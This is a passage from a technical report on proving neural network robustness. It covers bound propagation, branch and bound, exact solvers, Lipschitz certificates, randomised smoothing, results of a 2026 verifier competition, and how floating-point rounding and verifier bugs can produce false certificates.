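for x < 0: f(x) = 0.2 − 0.5x, which is more than 0.2

Both cases are exact, so the proof succeeds without any choice of slope.

Deeper neurons are harder to split on. The condition that a neuron's incoming value is positive rarely corresponds to a simple range of pixel values, so the verifier cannot just narrow the input ranges. If it ignored the condition, it would lose the benefit of the split. In the example, 0.2 + 0.5x falls to −0.3 if x can still go down to −1.

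Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a term for each condition. For the case x ≥ 0 they would subtract βx, where β is zero or positive:

f(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5x − βx

This inequality holds wherever x ≥ 0, because the subtracted amount is never negative there. The verifier can then minimise the right-hand side over the full range from −1 to 1, and with β = 0.5 the result is again 0.2. Wang and colleagues adjust β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Because these calculations run in parallel on graphics processors, their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. It became part of α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues.

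A verifier can also cut the input range into pieces. In the example, the interval method failed on the whole range, but it succeeds after cuts at 0 and 0.35, with bounds of 0.2, 0.025 and 0.05 on the three pieces. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses input cuts to verify controllers for physical systems, and reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Input cuts suit networks with a few inputs, such as a distance, an angle and some speeds. For a small colour photograph, cutting the range of each of its 3,072 values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

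If the bound for a case is still not positive, the verifier splits that case again. Once it has split every undecided neuron, each remaining case is linear and has an exact answer, which makes the method complete. However, k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and a trillion for 40. A positive bound on one case also covers every case it would have split into, so a good verifier settles most cases in large groups, and it runs out of time when it cannot.

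### Exact solvers and the reason for the cost

Other complete methods express the problem as a list of conditions and use a solver to check whether any input violates the specification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. They gave each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allowed the two to be temporarily inconsistent. The solver repairs one inconsistency at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this a lazy treatment of the ReLUs, because the solver often finds bounds that determine which case applies to a neuron before a split is necessary. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) presents Reluplex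 as a form of branch and bound.

In the example, the solver looks for an x between −1 and 1 where f(x) is zero or less. If x ≥ 0, the condition 0.2 + 0.5x ≤ 0 requires x to be at most −0.4, which is a contradiction. If x < 0, f(x) ≤ 0 requires x to be at least 0.4, which is also a contradiction. No such input exists, so the property holds.

Mixed-integer programming solves the same problem with a switch for each undecided neuron, a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. With a range from −1 to 1, the conditions on the output y are

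y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ a,  y ≤ x + 1 − a

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions would give y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is the upper line of the linear method. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from the switches, because a linear program without them is quick to solve, but each switch may double the number of cases.

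Katz and colleagues proved that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. They started from 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle in which one must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three conditions, and at least one of them must be true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can check a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The output for each clause is 1 if at least one of its conditions is true, and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up these outputs, and the verifier must check whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. The verification problem is NP-complete, and all known methods for such problems need exponential time in the worst case.

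This is a worst-case result, and actual networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so naive enumeration would have to check about 10⁹⁰ cases, but Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs. Checking one property still took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and timed out on the other four.

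In their local robustness tests, the proof for the slowest of five inputs took 6 seconds at a perturbation size of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at 0.1. The network was the same each time, but a larger perturbation set widens the range at every neuron, so more of the ranges include zero and more neurons are undecided. The number of undecided neurons is therefore a better guide to proof time than the total number of neurons.

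The tests also found that one network could give an advisory inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team then judged the behaviour acceptable, so the specification had been too strict. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but a report that none exists is much harder to check, so an authority has to trust the verifier or demand a proof that a separate program can check. Katz and colleagues left such proofs to future work.

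### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes proofs easier by changing the network. Where adversarial training uses the images that an attack has found, Gowal and colleagues reduce the loss on the worst scores that the interval bounds allow, giving the right category its lowest possible score and every other category its highest. Their full loss is

L = κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

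The training schedule starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to one half while raising ε. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that finding a good schedule for a new data set can take extensive experiments.

The one-neuron example shows what this training does. Replace the weight 0.5 by a number w that training can change:

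f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − wx

For any w from 0 to 1, the true smallest lead is 0.2 and the interval bound is 0.2 − w, so training against the bound reduces w. The interval method can prove nothing at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.1 it proves a lead of at least 0.1. This change makes the network easier to prove robust over this range without making it more robust. It may also affect accuracy, since the lead at x = −1 drops from 0.7 to 0.3.

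Real networks adapt in a similar way. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 31.6% of the test images using intervals alone. A mixed-integer solver with ten minutes per image raised this only to 32.0%, so the interval bounds had become nearly as good as the solver's slower ones.

Certified training can sharply reduce ordinary accuracy. On small versions of the ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 categories and ε = 1/255, an ordinary network misclassified 49% of clean images. A network with certified training misclassified 84%, and was both correct and certified on only 6%. These figures date from 2018, and methods have improved since. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 50% of the images, compared with 65% for the 2026 network of Melis and colleagues, though that network also lost ordinary accuracy.

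Maleki and Adibi note that certified accuracy may drop when the verifier uses a different bound from the one used in training, even though the network's actual robustness is the same. A developer who reports a certified accuracy should therefore name both the training and verification methods, and try a stronger verifier before concluding that the network isn't robust.

### Lipschitz certificates

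A Lipschitz certificate summarises the network's sensitivity in a single number. The Lipschitz constant L is the greatest possible change in the lead per unit of change in the input. If the lead at an input is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε can bring it down to zero, so the input has a

certified radius = lead / L

In the example, the lead changes by at most 0.5 per unit, so L = 0.5. At x = 0 the lead is 0.2, so the certified radius is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is too small to cover the range from −1 to 1. The calculation allows for the lead falling at the maximum rate in every direction, although it actually rises on both sides of zero.

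The constant used is usually an overestimate. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) explains that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so people usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. This assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, and the product can grow exponentially with depth. Even in the example, adding the greatest change of each term separately gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which shrinks the certified radius to 0.13.

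Developers can avoid this growth by designing every layer never to increase the distance between two inputs. The product is then at most 1, however many layers the network has. According to Delattre and Cao, such networks perform somewhat worse, need more data or more weights, and are hard to scale. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, are a particular problem because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

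This method is fast because a developer computes L once for the whole network, and each certificate then requires only one run of the network and a comparison. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) certifies inputs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor while accounting for rounding errors, which most verifiers ignore. A system could therefore check every camera image as it arrives. Passing the check would show that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct, because the new image has no label.

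These certificates usually measure a change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A limit of ε on each of n values allows a length of up to ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 2/255 on each value allows a length of up to about 0.43. A Lipschitz certificate therefore needs a radius of about 0.43 to cover the perturbation set from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Certified accuracies can be compared only after this conversion, which favours the method that measures the change to each value separately.

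### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier around an existing network, called the base classifier, without analysing the network's weights. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

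Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent answer, and p_B the probability of the next most frequent one. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose that σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

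R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof asks how far an attacker can lower p_A by moving the input. With two categories, the worst possible base classifier is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the movement. Moving the input by a length d then lowers the probability to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

Moving the input by 0.5 reduces a 99% vote share to about 91% at worst, and moving it by 1 reduces it to about 63% at worst. At 1.16, the share could fall to 50%, and the result of the vote may change. No base classifier can do worse than this, so the theorem holds for networks of any design and size.

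For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, it covers less than 1/255 per value, because the same distance is spread over about 150,000 values. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so the developer can raise σ to get a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.989, and the radius in the calculation above drops slightly to 1.15. The sample size also sets a ceiling. Even if all n copies agree, the data only support p_A ≥ α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001,

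p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,  R ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

A million copies would raise the ceiling only to about 4.3σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer for every input.

This guarantee is statistical. With α = 0.001, each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so 10,000 attempts could produce about ten. More samples or a smaller α reduce the risk but cannot remove it. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.5, about 300 agreeing samples would certify a radius of 1 with 99.9% confidence, whereas splitting at x = 0 proves the property with certainty.

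The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have an adversarial example well inside the certified radius. If engineers certify the smoothed classifier but install the base classifier to save time, the certificate does not apply to the installed product. An approval would have to cover the complete procedure, including the noise, the number of samples and the rule for ties.

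The vote is also an estimate, so Cohen and colleagues let the smoothed classifier abstain when the leading answer is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. The system therefore needs a safe response to abstentions, which an attacker may be able to force with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. On the hardware of the time, a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds and a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds, which would be too slow for certifying each image in flight.

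Noise also lowers accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. The certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Developers usually train the base classifier on noisy images to limit this loss. Delattre and Cao describe a later alternative, in which a separate image-generating network removes the noise before an ordinary classifier classifies the image. This method achieves higher certified accuracy without retraining, but running another large network on every sample adds computation.

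### The methods compared

The last column of the table applies each method to the one-neuron example at x = 0 with ε = 1.

| Method | What a positive result guarantees | Suitable networks | Cost and main weakness | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | The network's decision is the same throughout the perturbation set | Mainly networks with certified training | About two runs of the network; very loose on other networks | Fails, with a bound of −0.3 |
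| Linear bounds with optimised slopes | The same | Most common designs, within memory limits | Many passes through the network; may fail on robust inputs | Proves 0.2 at λ = 0.5 |
| Branch and bound | The same, and it always reaches an answer if given enough time | Networks with few undecided neurons, or few inputs | Up to 2^k cases for k undecided neurons; often runs out of time | Proves 0.2 after one split |
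| Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers | The same, and they always reach an answer if given enough time | Small and medium-sized networks, mostly with ReLUs | Exponential in the worst case; hours for some ACAS Xu properties | Prove that no counterexample exists |
| Lipschitz certificates | The network's decision is the same within a Euclidean radius | Networks designed for low sensitivity | Milliseconds per input; underestimate robustness and restrict the design | Fail, with a radius of at most 0.4 |
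| Randomised smoothing | The vote over noisy copies is the same within a Euclidean radius, with a stated chance of error | Any classifier that copes with noise | 10,000 to 100,000 runs per certificate, and many runs per prediction | Certifies the vote, with 99.9% confidence, from about 300 samples at σ = 0.5 |

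## How far proofs reach in 2026 and whether they hold for the software that runs

The yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, using 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. Research groups, often the same ones that build the verifiers, propose the tasks, and the entrants vote on which sets of tasks belong in the main track. The best verifier on a set gets 100 points and the others get a proportion of that, so a set of 12 tasks counts as much as a set of 1,080.

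The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A developer should not expect the same rate for robustness claims about a real product, because almost a third of the tasks concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs each, and the proposers shrank some other networks so that verifiers could handle them. Many teams also tune their verifiers to the tasks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds, settled 46%. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, presents it as an indication of what non-experts can achieve.

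### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen also proposed a set of tasks based on six image networks produced by certified training. To choose the tasks, he ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
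| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A better verifier could raise the proven accuracy only by resolving the time-outs. At 8/255, the standard network is proven robust on 35.49% of images and the verifier times out on 1.34%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The remaining 20 points of its ordinary accuracy come from images that it classifies correctly but that have adversarial examples. Better proof methods cannot recover those points, so any large improvement has to come from training.

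At 2/255, however, the wide network's true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may be more robust than the standard one, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because its robustness is harder to prove.

Provably robust networks are still much less accurate. A developer who wants proofs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would have to accept a network that classifies 57% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the most robust network on the public leaderboard. For most safety functions, the proofs would not be worth this loss of accuracy.

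Proofs also take a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing a result. The competition used 60 of these tasks, including 18 that had timed out before. The winner settled 38 of the 60, and the third-best entry on this set settled 20.

### From five inputs to a million

Verifiers work best on small networks with a few physical inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which uses 45 such networks. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six layers with 300 neurons in total and computes a score for each of five advisories: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network covers one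 combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine.

The specifications describe whole regions of encounters. One requires that the network never advise "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of inputs in the region, so an engineer learns much more from it than from a certificate for a single photograph. But it covers only one advisory at a time and leaves out how the aircraft then move.

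In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the 116-second limit for each task. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third overall, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 tasks, whereas in 2017 Reluplex took days on a single property.

The table shows how the winner did as the number of inputs grew.

| Network | Inputs | Tasks | Proved | Counterexamples |
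|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Reduced object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| VGG16, everyday photographs | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A second Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

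The object detector is a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used design that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. It replaces the main part of YOLO's network with a much smaller one and takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full high-definition video frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The specification requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence, so the network could report additional objects that aren't there without violating it.

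VGG16 has 138 million weights, far more than any other network in the table, yet the winner proved all 18 tasks. Each proof covers one photograph, and the permitted changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes, and nobody has reported a certified accuracy for the network. The result shows that a large number of weights does not by itself rule out a proof. The number of undecided neurons matters more, and few neurons are undecided when only one pixel changes.

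Lipschitz certificates, which cover changes to one input up to a given Euclidean length, work on larger networks. Murray notes that recent work has applied them to networks with a billion parameters.

Memory is another limit, because a verifier normally keeps the whole network and its bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two processors and assembled each layer only when the calculation reached it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. This let them complete a proof on the larger of the competition's two CIFAR-100 networks, which has 19 convolutional layers. But during branch and bound the adjustable slopes use more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights does not remove the limit.

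### How rounding can undo a certificate

Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the results of most operations have to be rounded. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the result of an addition there is rounded to a multiple of 0.0625.

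Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and two scores:

y₁ = ReLU(x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000,  y₂ = 0.01

In exact arithmetic, y₁ equals x for every small x. At x = 0.05, the first category leads by 0.04, and with ε = 0.03 that lead cannot fall below 0.01. A verifier can therefore certify the input, but a 32-bit computer produces a different result.

| x | x + 1,000,000 after rounding | y₁ | Lead | Decision |
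|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 | First category |
| 0.025 | 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.01 | Second category |

The input 0.025 is inside the perturbation set, so the running program has an adversarial example that the certificate rules out. The proof is correct, but it is about a different function from the one the computer evaluates.

A malicious supplier could choose these weights, though no sensible developer would. Murray used the same trick on three image networks to attack a Lipschitz certifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes this certifier, which calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct. Murray added between one and four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The handwritten-digit network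 was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another ordinary image within the radius that the running network classified differently. The same search refuted 204 certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of its certified images. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

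Without the manipulation, Murray found no false certificates among the test images at the usual radii, only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained network in 32-bit arithmetic, though an authority has no proof of this unless someone bounds the rounding error. Rounding matters more with shorter number formats, which many specialised chips use because they are faster. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009.

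George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) recount in *TORCHLEAN* that Jia and Rinard exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims as early as 2020. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) recall in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* an earlier failure in which an error in converting numbers from one type to another destroyed a space rocket worth $370 million.

Rounding can break other specifications too. The function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of S-shaped sigmoid functions because it takes less computation, always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, Manino and colleagues get 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof in exact arithmetic that a larger input never lowers the output would therefore not hold for this program. The order of additions also affects the result, so the same weights can give different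 outputs on different chips.

Mistakes can also enter before any arithmetic takes place. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format for the verifier, and compile it again for the product. George and colleagues list errors that survive such conversions, including wrong padding at the edges of an image, swapped data axes and different preprocessing of the input. The proof then holds for a network that differs from the one installed.

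### False proofs and how to catch them

A verifier is a program, and its bugs can produce false certificates even under exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues found two such bugs in an earlier certifier. The first made it underestimate the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights in one layer. They took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes what the network computes. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The second bug made the certifier accept any input for which all the network's scores were equal, although the smallest change to such an input could change the network's decision.

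The 2026 competition counted incorrect results for eight of the 13 verifiers in the main track.

| Verifier | Final place | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The error count includes both invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, and false proofs, which could put an unsafe network into service. Agate's developer attributes the verifier's poor result to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. The totals do not show how many of the other errors were false proofs.

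Many false proofs could also go unnoticed. The organisers rarely know the right answer to a task in advance, so they reject a proof only when another entrant produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition scored 204 of them as correct proofs.

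ACT's results on the vision transformers raise a similar doubt. ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks and received full marks, while the overall winner proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The proposers had removed nearly all tasks where an attack could find an adversarial example, so the other entrants had little chance of refuting a false proof.

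SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks built to contain a known counterexample that is hard for PGD to find. If a verifier reports a proof on a task with a planted counterexample, the proof is wrong. On the 60 tasks in 2026, α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs, 45 valid counterexamples and one incorrect result. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results, but none on most of the other benchmark sets.

The organisers also tightened the rule for counterexamples. In earlier years they allowed small violations of the specification's limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both counted as right. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the entrant kept its points,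 but the counterexample could not overturn another verifier's proof.

That standard program also uses floating-point arithmetic. Under this rule, a verifier that certified the one-neuron network above would lose 150 points if a rival submitted x = 0.025, even though its proof is correct for real numbers. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may depend on the software that runs the network, and call the rule a compromise.

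### A verifier that an AI wrote

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes the code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 main-track tasks, only 56 fewer than a verifier that several universities have developed for years, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. (Bak is also a co-author of the competition report, but the results and scoring scripts are public.)

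The absence of false proofs is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, because when a verifier finds a counterexample by searching, its proof code never has to reject the false property. The informative tasks are those where a counterexample exists but the verifier misses it. Comparing Vibecheck with α,β-CROWN on each set reveals at least 22 such tasks, including 14 on traffic signs and six with planted counterexamples. Vibecheck left all 22 unsettled, as a sound verifier should. But if they were a random sample of such tasks, zero false proofs would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-proof rate of up to 13%.

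The same reservation applies to verifiers that people wrote, several of which did worse. Few people may have studied Vibecheck's code in detail, which is a more specific worry. Like other teams, its developers could also test their verifier on public tasks from earlier years.

AI also makes it much easier to build a second verifier, so an authority could ask for two that agree. This would catch many programming errors, but not those the two share. Vibecheck uses some of the same bounding methods as α,β-CROWN, and an AI may repeat mistakes from published code. Comparing the verifiers' results also would not reveal a rounding problem that both ignore.

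### Remedies and their limits

A floating-point-aware verifier subtracts an allowance for rounding before it issues a certificate. Murray worked this out for Lipschitz certificates. The new condition is

lead − L × ε − E > 0

where E bounds the rounding error at the certified input plus the largest rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set. In the one-neuron example, each of the two errors can reach half the spacing between numbers, or 0.03125. The check gives 0.0525 − 0.03 − 0.0625 = −0.04, so the certifier refuses. Murray's certifier refused every one of the false certificates found earlier. Its bound holds for any order of additions, so one certificate can cover different chips if they follow the same standard rounding rules.

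Allowing for rounding error only slightly reduced the share of certified images on most of the networks Murray tested. The share fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 inputs are long vectors compared with the certified radius, so the rounding allowance is large compared with the effect of the perturbation. Network size does not explain the drop, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. Murray raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95% by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measuring how far the 32-bit values were from the 64-bit ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images. It also covers only certain simple designs, with activation functions such as ReLU that need no rounding.

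Another option is to verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software, which already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The tools have improved since 2018, but they are still far from able to replace the specialised verifiers.

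Machine-checked certifiers deal with bugs in the verifier. Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a tool that checks whether code meets its specification, to prove that their certifier never accepts a non-robust input. This rules out the bugs they had found in the earlier certifier. Their proof still assumed, unrealistically, that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray removed this assumption and verified the new theory in the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step of a mathematical argument, but the certifier that runs is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Combining verified code with a realistic model of the computer is future work.

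Murray wrote much of the Rocq proof with AI tools. This is less troubling than an AI-written verifier because Rocq rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the definitions, the stated assumptions and the final theorem.

Proof checking applies the same principle to each individual result. The verifier writes down its argument, and a small separate program confirms it. For the function f(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x from the explanation of branch and bound, the record could consist of two cases with a multiplier of 0.5 in each:

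for x ≥ 0: f(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5x − 0.5x = 0.2

for x < 0: f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 0.5x + 0.5x = 0.2

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that no multiplier is negative and that the sums are right. These checks do not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers, so the verifier can be as complicated as its developers like, and an AI can write it. An authority would have to trust only the checker, which is short enough for people to review or for a proof assistant to verify.

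Hard tasks can produce millions of cases, all of which the verifier must record and the checker must process. The competition does not yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. A checker that uses exact arithmetic is also subject to the rounding problem.

TorchLean tries to close more of these gaps at once. George and colleagues define a network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, and use that definition to run the network, train it and check certificates from outside verifiers. TorchLean can interpret the same network with exact numbers or with 32-bit rounding. This removes the conversion between the network the verifier examines and the one the developer runs. But for speed, TorchLean runs the heavy calculations in ordinary graphics-processor code, which George and colleagues treat as unverified. An applicant who used TorchLean would still need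 conventional evidence that this code and the chip it runs on calculate what the definition requires.

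## What a robustness certificate does not cover

If the verifier has no bugs, rounding errors are bounded, and the car or aircraft runs exactly the network that engineers examined, a certificate establishes that the network keeps the same decision for every change in one perturbation set around one input. That decision may still be wrong, and the network will meet inputs that nobody certified. It may also meet disturbances outside the perturbation set, including ones chosen by an attacker. The difference between the property that engineers prove and the behaviour that safety requires is often called the specification gap.

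### New inputs

A developer may certify ten thousand test images, but a camera in service can produce that many new ones in minutes. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack, however the attacker alters inputs within the perturbation set. (ℓp denotes a family of ways to measure a change, including the largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean length.) A standard sampling bound extends this result from test images to unseen ones. If a developer certifies 66% of 10,000 images, the share of unseen images that could be certified is at least about 64%, with 99.9% confidence.

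The sampling bound requires the new inputs to come from the same source as the test images. The theorem also requires that the right answer never change within the perturbation set. Mangal and colleagues consider this a mild assumption and cite evidence that standard image collections satisfy a version of it. The assumption is less safe on a road, where a distant speed limit sign may fill only a few pixels and a 30 may look almost the same as an 80.

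Alternatively, the system can certify each input as it arrives and withhold its decision when the check fails. This avoids relying on a sample, but the new input has no label, so nobody knows whether the certified decision is correct.

### Stable decisions can be wrong

To illustrate the problem, Cullen and colleagues use a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same category, with a probability of 0.75. Under randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, although the classifier is useless.

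They also argue that a certificate cannot distinguish an altered input from a genuine one. For example, a network might reduce each image to a single number x and report a stop sign if x is below zero and a speed limit sign otherwise. A real stop sign gives x = −0.3. An attacker alters it until x = 0.3, and the network reports a speed limit sign. Both images are 0.3 from the threshold, so they have the same certified radius, and a check with ε = 0.2 accepts both.

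Mangal and colleagues prove that an input which passes such a check is not an adversarial example if the attacker can move the input by at most ε. In the example, an attacker limited to 0.2 could have reached x = 0.3 only from between 0.1 and 0.5, where the network already reported a speed limit, so the attack would not have changed the decision. The actual attacker moved the image by 0.6. Both results are correct, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the decision stays constant if the attacker respects the limit, but the two groups disagree over whether a defender can count on the attacker doing so.

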